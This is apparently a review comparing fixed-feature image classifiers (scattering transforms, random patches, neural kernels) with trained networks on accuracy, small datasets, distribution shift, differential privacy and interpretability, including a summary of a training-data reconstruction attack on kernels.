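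The new network alternates learned channel mixing with fixed wavelets and a modulus, which is its only nonlinearity. It reaches 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% top-1 on ImageNet. In a second version, each layer also passes on its wavelet responses without the modulus, so later layers can still use the phase where exact position matters. This version reaches 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 69.9% on ImageNet, again equal to ResNet-18.

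Guth and colleagues then replaced the modulus with functions that change the strength of a response but keep its phase. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Nonlinear step | Without shortcut | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Soft threshold | 63.3% | 77.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 59.3% | 80.8% |
| Sigmoid | 61.5% | 83.0% |
| Soft sign | 60.1% | 80.5% |

Without the shortcut, all four replacements do worse than a standard scattering transform, which uses the modulus but no learned mixing and reaches 72.3%. Repeating a threshold also brings little benefit in theory. Guth and colleagues prove that if the phases after one threshold are random and independent of the strengths, no change of coordinates can make the code much sparser. They estimate numerically that such a change could reduce the sum of the strengths by at most 11%.

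Ordinary networks have no complex numbers or modulus, but they can approximate the modulus by adding up the positive parts of a ripple filter's response at four evenly spaced phases. Trained first layers often contain filters that differ only in phase.

This also casts doubt on sparsity as the explanation for the dictionary network's accuracy. The network's code cannot be negative, so each step removes signs as well as small values. Guth and colleagues suggest that removing the signs, rather than sparsity, raises accuracy in such networks. Their experiments do not test the dictionary network directly, and its input has already lost most of its phase, so sparsity may still contribute there.

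### What has to be learned

A standard scattering transform filters each map separately, so it loses information about where edges of different directions meet. Suppose one map marks horizontal edges and another marks vertical edges, at four positions on a ring. In picture A, both maps are (1, 0, 1, 0), so the edges meet at corners. In picture B, the horizontal map is the same but the vertical map is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the edges never meet. Filtering each map and averaging the modulus of the result gives the same numbers for both pictures, because the vertical maps differ only by a shift.

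Adding the maps first gives (2, 0, 2, 0) for A and (1, 1, 1, 1) for B. A filter that takes half the difference between neighbours, followed by the modulus and an average, now gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Learned channel mixing can combine maps this way in every layer.

A fixed transform could include such sums, but it would have to include all of them. The 1,251 channels of a scattering transform on ImageNet form 781,875 pairs, before counting different weights or larger groups. Fixed kernels have the same problem with products of pixels. Training avoids this problem by using the labels to select a few hundred combinations per layer.

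Learning the spatial filters matters less than learning the mixing. The network with only a modulus and no shortcut uses fixed wavelets for all its spatial filters, but its learned mixing closes 37 points of the 43-point gap between standard scattering and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Similarly, training SimplePatch's patches instead of sampling them barely changed its accuracy.

The last 6 points come from the shortcut, but why it helps is harder to determine. The shortcut lets the next layer take weighted sums of wavelet responses before any nonlinear step. A weighted sum of wavelets is a new filter, so this version can learn spatial filters. Guth and colleagues attribute its advantage to keeping information about position, but part of it may come from these learned filters.

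These networks restrict what training can change, but they can learn more parameters than a network without that restriction. The networks of Zarka, Guth and Mallat with channel mixing have between 27.6 and 31.2 million parameters on ImageNet, while ResNet-18 has 11.7 million. Fixed wavelets produce many more channels per layer than learned filters do, so the mixing matrices have to be large.

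## Where do fixed features match or beat learned ones?

Fixed features do comparatively well when labelled images are scarce, when the test images come from a different source than the training images, or when privacy rules require adding noise during training. Networks learn better features than a formula provides when they have enough labelled images and no such limits on training. Most of the wins for fixed features are over networks trained from scratch, and using features pretrained on other images often removes the advantage.

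### Kernels on small training sets

Kernels need little compute on small datasets, since 1,000 images require a table of only a million similarities. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared the CNTK with a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) on random subsets of CIFAR-10, using 10 to 1,280 training images and 20 subsets of each size. The 14-layer CNTK was more accurate at every size up to 640 images, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. At 1,280 images, ResNet-34 was slightly more accurate.

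The researchers suggest that kernels do well with a few dozen training images because their predictions vary less. A network's predictions depend on its random initial weights, and training on so few images does little to reduce that dependence. Kernel regression has a single solution for a given training set. Learning features also helps less in this setting, because so few labels provide little information about which combinations of inputs matter.

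However, ResNet-34 was a weak opponent. Arora and colleagues trained it with default settings and did not tune it for small datasets. Shankar and colleagues repeated the experiment with their Myrtle kernels and a 5-layer Myrtle network, with and without batch normalisation:

| Training images | CNTK | ResNet-34 | Myrtle kernel, 5 layers | Myrtle network, 5 layers | Same network, batch normalisation | Gaussian Myrtle kernel, 10 layers |
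|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 14.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| 80 | 25.5% | 23.3% | 32.6% | 19.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| 320 | 36.6% | 33.2% | 46.0% | 34.8% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 49.1% | 60.5% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 64.4% |

Without batch normalisation, the network is 6 to 18 points less accurate than the kernel of the same design. Adding batch normalisation makes the network more accurate than that kernel at every size, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and more accurate than the CNTK by 4 to 13 points. The kernel's large lead therefore came from a training problem in the network.

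Shankar and colleagues conclude that well-trained networks outperform both types of kernel on small datasets, but their strongest kernel is an exception. With 80 or more images, the 10-layer Gaussian kernel beats the 5-layer network with batch normalisation by 0.6 to 3.1 points. They did not train a 10-layer network with batch normalisation on these subsets, so the difference may come from depth.

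Tuning also decided a related comparison on 90 small tabular datasets. Arora and colleagues found the NTK about one point more accurate than a Gaussian kernel, but the difference disappeared when Shankar and colleagues tuned both kernels more carefully, averaging over four validation splits instead of using one.

### Scattering on small training sets

*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) tests scattering features on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of chest X-rays, where the task is to detect COVID-19. Some of its classifiers are linear. Others are hybrids, which put a trained wide residual network on top of the fixed scattering transform. The paper compares both with networks trained directly on the pixels:

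| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | X-rays, 100 images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear | 36.0% | 48.1% | 53.3% | 81.1% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Scattering, hybrid | 43.2% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 80.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Wide residual network | 38.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.2% | 52.1% | 64.4% | 74.0% | 86.5% | 90.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier beats ResNet-50 when both have 100 training images, but it never beats the wide residual network. The hybrid leads at 100 images and falls behind at 500. Its wavelets already provide tolerance to small shifts and deformations, so its trained layers don't have to learn this from so few images.

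An earlier experiment with the same kind of hybrid found a larger advantage over the wide residual network. With 100 training images, the hybrid scored 38.9% and the wide residual network 34.7%; with 500, they scored 54.7% and 46.5%; and with 1,000, 62.0% and 60.0%. The main difference between the experiments seems to be data augmentation. The earlier one only shifted and mirrored the training images, while *Parametric Scattering Networks* also uses AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image alterations. With 500 images, the wide residual network is 16 points more accurate in the newer experiment, where it slightly outperforms the hybrid instead of trailing it by 8 points.

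The newer network also beats the best kernel, reaching 71.4% with 1,000 images, while the 10-layer Gaussian kernel reaches 64.4% with 1,280 images and no augmentation. This is not quite a fair test of learning from 1,000 images, because the AutoAugment recipe was itself derived from data and so brings in information from outside the small training set.

A little learning can help even with few images. *Parametric Scattering Networks* also lets training adjust each wavelet's width, frequency, direction and elongation. With two scales and eight directions, that is 64 numbers. At 500 images, adjusting them raises the linear classifier's accuracy from 48.1% to 52.7%. Letting training change every pixel of the wavelets instead lowers it to 47.1%, since 500 images are too few to determine so many values. Adjusting the 64 numbers on unlabelled images works just as well as using the labels, giving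 52.9%.

On the X-rays, the linear classifier on fixed scattering features is slightly more accurate than the wide residual network at all three sizes. With only 400 test images, these differences are within the experiment's uncertainty, so the two methods are about equal. The linear classifier has about half a million trained parameters, and the network has 22 million.

Fixed features beat learned ones most clearly on KTH-TIPS2, a collection of photographs of 11 materials. The photographs of each material are divided into four groups. The classifiers train on one group per material, 1,188 images in total, and are tested on the other three. The linear classifier on scattering features reaches 66.2% accuracy, the wide residual network 51.2% and ResNet-50 45.0%. Wavelet averages describe a texture well without training, while a network trained on only one group per material can easily learn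 details that don't carry over to the others.

Hybrids also did well on STL-10, which has ten classes of 96-by-96 photographs. With 1,000 training images, a hybrid reaches 76.0% accuracy. The best earlier network trained only on labelled images reaches 70.1%, even though its designers used 4,000 more images to tune it. Methods that learn features from STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images reach at most 75.4% in the same comparison.

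That last result predates modern pretraining, and *Parametric Scattering Networks* acknowledges that it did not test pretrained networks. Arora and colleagues did use one. They took features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared how well a linear SVM and a CNTK could use them to classify images from VOC07, a collection of photographs that each show one or more kinds of object. Each classifier was trained with one to eight positive examples per class. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every kind of object, the classifier ranks all the images containing it above all the others.

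With eight positive examples and features from the network's last block of layers, the linear SVM scores 79.6 and the one-layer CNTK scores 80.4. With features from a middle block, they score 25.3 and 27.8. Replacing the linear classifier with the kernel adds 0.8 to 2.5 points, while using features from the last block instead of the middle one adds more than 50. When suitable pretrained features are available, a fixed kernel is therefore more useful as a classifier on top of them than as a replacement for them.

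### Test images from another hospital or country

Features fitted to images from one hospital may depend on its microscopes and stains, and then fail elsewhere. Wavelets are not fitted to data, so they cannot acquire this dependence. Fichera and colleagues tested whether this helps, using a method they call Bayesian scattering. It feeds scattering features into a Gaussian process, whose variance indicates how uncertain each prediction is.

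The tasks are regression problems, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class:

- **Nuclei.** Predict how many pixels of a 64-by-64 tissue image belong to cell nuclei. The training and test images come from different institutions, which prepare and stain their samples differently.
- **Skin lesions.** Predict how many pixels belong to a lesion. The training images come from Austria and the test images from Australia.
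- **Wealth.** Predict an index of household assets from satellite images of African countries. The training and test countries are different.

For each task, Fichera and colleagues drew 1,000 training images and 250 test images at random and repeated this five times. They also put Gaussian processes on frozen features from two families of pretrained networks, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, and trained an ensemble of five small ConvNeXt networks from end to end. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), with a range where two network sizes differ:

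| Method | Nuclei, pixels | Wealth index |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, Gaussian process | 392 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2, Gaussian process | 447 | 0.53 |
| ConvNeXt, Gaussian process | 490–513 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Ensemble trained end to end | 475 | 0.63 |
| Trivial baseline | 635 | 0.90 |

Scattering still has the lowest error on nuclei when compared with pretrained features. But the error varies by about 46 pixels between the five repetitions, and Fichera and colleagues describe scattering and DINOv2 as on par. With the full training set of 10,808 images, the gap between scattering and the larger DINOv2 model shrinks from 55 pixels to 17. On skin lesions, scattering is clearly better than DINOv2 and about as good as ConvNeXt.

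Scattering predicts wealth from satellite images worse than any of the pretrained features and about as well as the ensemble. The pretrained networks do better even though they were built for three colour channels and the satellite images have eight, so the researchers had to process each channel separately.

A likely reason scattering does better than DINOv2 on the medical tasks is that counting nuclei depends on fine local texture, which wavelets measure directly, whereas estimating wealth probably requires recognising things such as roads and buildings. Independence from the training images cannot explain the advantage, because the DINOv2 features are also frozen and so are not fitted to the training hospital.

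Fichera and colleagues also measured the quality of each method's uncertainty estimates using the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for accurate predictions and rises steeply when a model gives a wrong answer high probability. On nuclei, it is 0.82 for scattering, 0.84 to 0.89 for DINOv2 and 11.0 for the ensemble, so the ensemble is badly overconfident.

Most of this benefit comes from the Gaussian process rather than the wavelets. On skin lesions, replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble of small networks on the same scattering features lowered the error slightly, from 543 to 512 pixels, but raised the negative log-likelihood from 1.3 to 18.6. Fixed features alone therefore don't prevent overconfidence, and pretrained features with a Gaussian process can be just as well calibrated.

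Scattering was also competitive with Uni-Mol, a network pretrained on molecules, in a search for molecules with a desired property. Fichera and colleagues started with 50 random molecules and used the predictions and their uncertainties to choose which to evaluate next. For flat molecules, represented as images of their electron density, scattering came close to the best available molecule after about 10 further choices, while Uni-Mol needed somewhat more. Fixed features suit this problem because its symmetries are known exactly.

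### Training with privacy guarantees

Trained models can leak information about their training data, which matters if the images are medical records. Differential privacy limits this leakage. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 3, adding or removing one person's image can make any outcome at most about 20 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

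The standard training method, DP-SGD, changes gradient descent by first limiting each image's gradient to a maximum length C, so that no single image has a large influence. It then averages the gradients over a batch of about B images and adds noise with standard deviation σC/B to every entry, where σ sets the noise level.

Scattering features are especially convenient under differential privacy because computing them for one image involves no other image, and so uses none of the privacy budget. Whitening or patches computed from the private images would need their own privacy protection.

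In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) trained a linear classifier on scattering features with DP-SGD. At ε = 3, it classified 67.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 59.2% for a convolutional network trained on pixels. The best earlier network reached 66.2%, but with a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 7.53). The linear classifier was also more accurate on MNIST (98.7% against 98.1%) and Fashion-MNIST (89.5% against 86.1%).

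A natural explanation is that noise hurts large models more. The averaged gradient is never longer than C, whatever the model's size, but the noise has an entry for every parameter, so its length is about √d · σC/B for a model with d parameters. Quadrupling the number of parameters therefore doubles the length of the noise.

Tramèr and Boneh found that model size does not explain their result. Their linear classifier has 155,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, and shrinking the network from 551,000 to 168,000 parameters barely changed its accuracy. On MNIST, the linear classifier is more accurate even though it is larger, with 40,000 parameters to the network's 26,000.

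The models differ in how fast they learn. Noisy training works best with steps about ten times smaller than usual, so that the noise averages out over many steps. But every step uses some of the privacy budget, which limits the number of steps. Even without noise, a classifier on scattering features improves quickly with small steps, while a network on raw pixels improves slowly. The network therefore uses up the privacy budget before it has learned good features.

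More data eases this limit because each image then affects the model less, so the same privacy budget allows more training steps. Tramèr and Boneh added labelled images similar to CIFAR-10 and estimated that a network needs about ten times as much private data to outperform scattering.

Pretraining removes the advantage much more cheaply. Tramèr and Boneh replaced the scattering features with those of networks trained on public images, and kept the private linear classifier:

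| Features for the linear classifier | ε | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 3 | 67.0% |
| Network trained on labelled CIFAR-100 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Network trained on unlabelled ImageNet | 2 | 92.7% |

*Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also finds that features learned from a single public image, altered in many ways, work better than scattering under private training.

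Later networks overtook scattering on CIFAR-10 even without public photographs. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, credit two advances. De and colleagues reached the best private accuracy of the time with wide residual networks. Tang and colleagues then did better by starting from a network pretrained on images generated by random processes. They trained only a linear classifier on its features, so their result can be compared directly with linear scattering.

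Without any noise, Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifier on scattering features reaches only 71.1% accuracy, so better private training could add at most about 4 points. Networks reach much higher accuracy without noise, and every improvement in private training brings them closer to it.

Pretraining is less certain to help with the images that most need privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, while medical images may have few counterparts in public collections. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how much public data would help a hospital, so the researchers propose chest X-rays and retinal photographs as benchmarks.

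## Does a complete specification make a classifier transparent?

A complete specification is not enough to make a classifier transparent. A list of filters and weights completely specifies a fixed-feature classifier, but published weights do the same for a trained neural network, and few people would call such a network transparent. What else transparency requires depends on what one means by the word.

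### Several meanings of one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He separates three properties that people often mix up:

- Simulatability means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and carry out every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might stand for patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150.
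- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for instance, that it reaches a single solution.

Lipton argues that linear models are usually algorithmically transparent, but that they lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. Image classifiers with fixed features tend to have both problems.

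Some later authors use a test for algorithmic transparency that is easier to pass. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar known example, as transparent because their procedure is clear. All fixed-feature classifiers pass this test, but so does any trained network with published weights. Lipton's version, which concerns training, better separates fixed-feature classifiers from trained networks.

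Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data. She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. By contrast, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's properties as nested levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

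A user of scattering software can have one of Creel's forms of transparency without another, because they can know the formula for the transform without knowing how a program computes it. Kymatio, a widely used library, uses Fourier transforms. Zhang and colleagues wrote a version that repeatedly applies small filters and shrinks the image.

A known formula also makes errors easier to find. Creel describes cosmologists who found coding errors by running the same model in two software packages and comparing the results. Two programs for the scattering transform should likewise agree on every image. Engineers can also run one trained network in two programs, but agreement only confirms that the code is right, not that the weights do what anyone intended.

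Run transparency, which means knowing how a program was actually executed, matters most for kernels. Storing the similarities between images as 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers can lower a kernel's accuracy, even though the formula stays the same.

### Counting the weights

A linear classifier has one weight per feature and class, and a kernel classifier has one coefficient per training image and class. The scattering counts are for the usual settings, with no further pooling.

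| Classifier | Calculation | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 15,552 features × 10 classes | 155,520 |
| Scattering, ImageNet | 245,196 features × 1,000 classes | 245 million |
| SimplePatch, CIFAR-10, 60,000 patches | Two linear steps with 128 channels between them | At least 7.7 million |
| Kernel, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images × 10 classes | 500,000 |
| Kernel, CIFAR-10 enlarged twentyfold | 1 million images × 10 classes | 10 million |
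| ResNet-18, ImageNet | All layers trained | 11.7 million |

The ImageNet figure is for the standard 1,251 channels. The four-phase version that Zarka and colleagues use needs about 302 million weights. Averaging every channel over the whole image would reduce the standard figure to 1.25 million, but the classifier would have no information about where anything is in the picture.

None of these classifiers is simulatable. After computing the features, a person who did one multiplication per second without a break would need 43 hours to apply the CIFAR-10 weights to a single image and almost eight years to apply the ImageNet weights. With a convolutional kernel, the person would have to compare the image with 50,000 others and, for each comparison, fill in tables of about a million entries at every layer. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is vague, but thinks that, given human limits,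 people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

He also says that a compact network can be more transparent than a very large linear model. ResNet-18 has about a twentieth as many learned parameters as the scattering classifier for ImageNet. However, it uses most of them at many positions in the image, so one prediction takes far more steps than its parameter count suggests. Lipton allows for this by suggesting two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a prediction.

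The families differ more in the other two properties:

| Classifier | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | No | Partly, since each coefficient has a known recipe | Yes |
| Random filters | No | No | Yes |
| Patches | No | Partly, since people can look at each patch | Yes, with an ordinary linear classifier |
| Kernels | No | Partly, since each coefficient belongs to a training image | Yes |
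| Trained network | No | Mostly not | No |

Kernel ridge regression has the clearest training algorithm, because a formula gives its only solution. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has no such formula, but its loss is convex and has a single minimum, which gradient descent can reach from any starting point.

SimplePatch as published is an exception, because Thiry and colleagues train the two linear steps of its classifier together. Suppose each step is a single number, u and v, and the best classifier multiplies the feature by uv = 1. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are solutions, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), is not, so the error surface is not a bowl. The usual proof that training finds the one best classifier does not apply, so even a linear classifier can lack algorithmic transparency.

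### What a formula chosen in advance adds

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network's computation is also fully specified mathematically. But a scattering transform has a short specification. The wavelet formula, the number of scales and directions, and the maximum order fit in a few lines and determine all 245,196 features of an ImageNet image. A trained network's feature map takes millions of numbers to write down. Its training program and data specify how to produce those numbers, but nobody can tell what they will be without running the program.

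A formula chosen in advance also lets mathematicians prove properties of the features before anyone has collected a training image. For example, the scattering transform never increases the distance between two images, whatever the classification task. Researchers can prove bounds for trained networks too, but these usually depend on the weights, so they have to be checked again after each training run.

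Labels cannot influence data-independent features, which is the most useful property for an auditor. If the labels contain a bias or a misleading pattern, training can only have stored it in the classifier's weights. This narrows the search, but the problem may still be hard to find among 155,520 weights.

Decomposability would make it easier to notice when a model has learned a misleading pattern. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. When "asthma" is a named column with its own weight, a doctor can notice the problem. If a scattering classifier learned to recognise a hospital by the texture of its X-rays, the evidence would probably be spread over thousands of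 weights, none of which would look suspicious by itself.

A short specification also doesn't guarantee that the parts mean anything. A few lines of code and a random seed reproduce a bank of random filters. Theorists can prove how such filters behave on average, but no single filter stands for anything in an image.

### What a scattering coefficient means

Every scattering coefficient has a path, the list of wavelets that produced it, such as a fine vertical wavelet followed by a coarse horizontal one. Because the classifier adds up weighted coefficients, its score for a class splits exactly into contributions from each path and each position in the image. For example, a user could learn that fine vertical detail in the upper left corner added 0.3 to the score for "cat".

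Correlated features make such contributions hard to trust. Suppose two coefficients are almost always equal. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then give almost the same scores, yet the last pair suggests that the second coefficient is strong evidence against the class. Lipton gives a similar medical example in which vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and weakened immunity. Scattering features for neighbouring scales, directions and positions often overlap, so their weights are likely to have this problem.

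The path also gives little information about what in the picture caused the response. In *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction via Scattering Transform*, Saito and Weber (2025) report that they had used scattering to classify sonar signals, textures and music with excellent results, but could not identify which features of the original signals were responsible. They write that a coefficient's true meaning in the original signal "has been elusive", because the transform is nonlinear and only the path is known. Taking the modulus and averaging discard information, so many different signals produce the same coefficient.

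Their remedy is to search for a signal that the classifier considers typical of a class:

1. Compute the scattering coefficients of the training signals.
2. Train a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight and so sets most of them to zero.
3. For each class k, find the signal x that minimises 1/pₖ(x) + μ‖x‖₁ + ν‖∇x‖₂.

Here pₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The second term favours signals that are zero almost everywhere, the third favours smooth ones, and μ and ν set their strengths. The gradient of the scattering transform jumps too often for ordinary gradient descent to work well, so Saito and Weber use differential evolution, which randomly combines candidate signals from a population and keeps the better ones.

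They tested the method on artificial signals of 128 samples. One task was to distinguish three shapes: a "cylinder", which rises abruptly, stays flat and falls abruptly; a "bell", which climbs gradually and then drops; and a "funnel", which jumps up and then declines. The classifier used 1,078 second-order coefficients and labelled about 99% of the test signals correctly. The signals found by the search mark the sudden end of the bell, the sudden start of the funnel and both edges of the cylinder, which are the places that distinguish the classes.

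In the other task, every signal is a noisy mixture of two of three overlapping triangles. For the class that mixes the two outer triangles, the search found a signal with little energy where the middle triangle would be. The classifier apparently recognises this class by the absence of the middle triangle, which would have been hard to guess from the weights.

These results are encouraging, but photographs are much harder. An ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values instead of 128 samples. People could also tell that the answers were sensible because they already knew what distinguished the artificial classes. The preference for sparse and smooth signals also shapes the result, and the search did not converge without it.

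Saito and Weber point out that the method works in principle for any model that outputs class probabilities, including a deep network. It gives what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about a model without showing how it works. He warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. Knowing the fixed features is not enough to explain the classifier here, so researchers use the kind of tool they would use on a black box.

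Groups of coefficients can be easier to interpret than single ones. Zhang and colleagues average every scattering coefficient over a photograph of a texture, then adjust an image of random noise until its averages match. The result looks like another sample of the same material, although the procedure does not copy the original arrangement. The averages together therefore describe what the texture looks like, which is useful for classifying materials, but a user still can't learn from them what any one weight is for.

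### Patches that people can look at

Patch features seem easier to understand because each one comes from a small picture. Thiry and colleagues whiten the patches, adjust their contrast and print parts of their dictionaries as grids of coloured squares. A square of 6 by 6 pixels can show an edge, a corner or a spot of colour, but not a recognisable object.

At every position in the image, SimplePatch marks the nearest 40% of the patches in its dictionary. With 60,000 stored patches, that is 24,000 marks per position. A mark on a patch with a green diagonal edge therefore means only that at least 60% of the dictionary is a worse match, not that the image contains such an edge there. The information is in the combination of marks, which is far too long for anyone to read.

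The score splits exactly by position, because averaging and the linear classifier only compute weighted sums. A programmer could colour each part of a photograph by how much it contributes to "frog" or "truck". BagNet offers the same kind of map with learned features and much higher accuracy. A classifier can therefore have this advantage without fixed features, as long as its design adds up local evidence.

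### Splitting a prediction among training images

Kernel classifiers connect a prediction to its training data more directly than any other method in this group. The score for a class is a weighted sum of similarities, so each training image xᵢ contributes exactly αᵢK(xᵢ, x), its coefficient times its similarity to the new image x.

Suppose the training set consists of two trucks with target +1 and a frog with target −1. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself and ½ to each of the others. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 then gives the coefficients 1.5, 1.5 and −2.5. A new image has the following similarities to the three:

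| Training image | Coefficient | Similarity to new image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Truck B | 1.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Frog | −2.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

The total is positive, so the classifier labels the image "truck". A user can see that truck A is the main evidence for this label and that the frog is strong evidence against it. Lipton notes that doctors justify decisions in a similar way when they refer to earlier cases.

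The contributions in this table show how the trained classifier adds up its score. Finding out how a training image affected that score requires a different calculation. Truck B contributes +0.6, and subtracting this from the score would leave −0.3. But removing truck B and retraining changes the other coefficients to 2 and −2, so the new score is 2 · 0.8 − 2 · 0.6 = +0.4. The classifier becomes more confident that the image is a truck, even though it lost a training image that supported this answer.

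With 50,000 training images, the list is no longer useful. Suppose 26,000 images each add 0.0001 to the score and the other 24,000 each subtract 0.0001. The total is +0.2, but any hundred images together account for at most 0.01, so showing a user the most important ones would explain almost nothing. Real kernels may be less extreme, but neural kernels give most pairs of images a substantial similarity. For the NTK with one hidden layer, two images at right angles have a similarity of 0.318, compared with 2 for identical images, so dissimilar images still contribute to the sum.

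Enlarging the training set twentyfold gives ten million coefficients. Summing the contributions of each photograph's altered copies brings the list back to 50,000 entries per class, which is no easier to read. A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the problem by using only the closest image or few images, but then most of the training set has no effect on the answer.

The list also does not explain why two images are similar. A deep convolutional kernel computes similarity through many rounds of comparing positions, and the user cannot tell from the final number whether shape, colour or background mattered. In the most accurate kernels, training images also have an influence that the list does not show. Whitening uses statistics from the whole training set, so each training image slightly changes the similarity between every pair of other images.

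### Recovering the training images

The owner of a kernel classifier can't publish it in full without publishing the training images, because the classifier works by computing how similar each new image is to them. This would often be unacceptable for medical photographs.

Keeping the training images secret and only answering queries may not protect them either. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the kernel's formula and the classifier's scores on images the attacker chooses. The attacker builds a stand-in classifier of the same form, with made-up training images and coefficients. An optimiser adjusts both to reduce the squared differences between the stand-in's scores and the real ones. As the scores converge, the made-up images can come to match the real training images.

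The researchers prove that a perfect match reveals the training images, for a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian kernel and the NTK. The attacker builds the stand-in from n made-up images with d values each, where n is at least the true number of training images. If the stand-in reproduces the classifier's answers to more than n(d + 2) random queries, then with probability 1 every training image is among the made-up ones. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, this takes about 1.5 million queries. The queries need no labels, so they can be artificial images. The theorem does not guarantee that an optimiser will find a perfect match.

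In practice, success in recovering training images depends heavily on the kernel. Barzilai and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images and counted a training image as recovered if it and one of the reconstructions were each other's closest match. Their stricter count also required the two to look alike, as judged by a threshold on a standard measure of image similarity.

| Kernel | Recovered | Recovered with good likeness |
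|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| Cubic polynomial | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| NTK | 23.2% | 4.6% |

With 700 made-up images instead of 500, the attack recovered 96.6% of the training images from the Laplace kernel, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact size of the training set. The NTK leaked far less than the simpler kernels. The experiments used only a hundredth of the CIFAR-10 training set, so it is unclear how well the attack works on classifiers as large as the most accurate ones. Researchers have also recovered training images from neural networks, but the earlier attacks that Barzilai and colleagues compare with theirs need access to the model's parameters.

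A published formula helps make this attack possible, because the attacker has to build a stand-in with the same kernel. Publishing it can therefore help people extract private images, as well as helping auditors.

### Interpreting a design and interpreting its weights

Zhang and colleagues propose a distinction that fits these classifiers well. A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if the same description applies whatever its weights are. The sparse-coding network that Zarka and colleagues put on top of a scattering transform is an example. It computes a sparse code for any dictionary, so this description does not reveal what the learned dictionary contains. (When the team let training choose a second matrix freely, even the generic description stopped being true.)

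Specific algorithmic interpretability requires an explanation of a network's particular weights. A scattering transform meets this requirement because each filter is a wavelet with a known size and direction. Ordinary training can remove this interpretability without changing the network's design, by moving the weights to values that no longer correspond to any known procedure. Zhang and colleagues call this the algorithmic alignment gap.

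Their solution is to start from the interpretable weights and keep the trained weights close to them. Before training, their convolutional network computes an exact scattering transform. They first train only the linear classifier, then all the weights together, with a penalty that grows as the filters move away from their starting values. Training can change the shape of the filters and mix neighbouring channels, which the original transform keeps separate.

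They also give a statistical reason for keeping the weights close to their starting values. They prove that if the weights stay within a distance R of the start and there are M training images, the gap between training and test error is at most a limit roughly proportional to R/√M. Halving the distance therefore tightens this limit about as much as quadrupling the number of images. They use the result to guide design and do not calculate actual error limits from it.

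The next table gives test accuracy with all the training images. "Anchored" is the network fine-tuned with the strongest penalty tested, and "free" is the same network fine-tuned without a penalty. The last column is for a network of the same design trained from random weights, also without a penalty.

| Dataset | Fixed scattering | Anchored | Free | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuroTex | 94.6% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
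| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| DTD | 35.4% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 34.1% |

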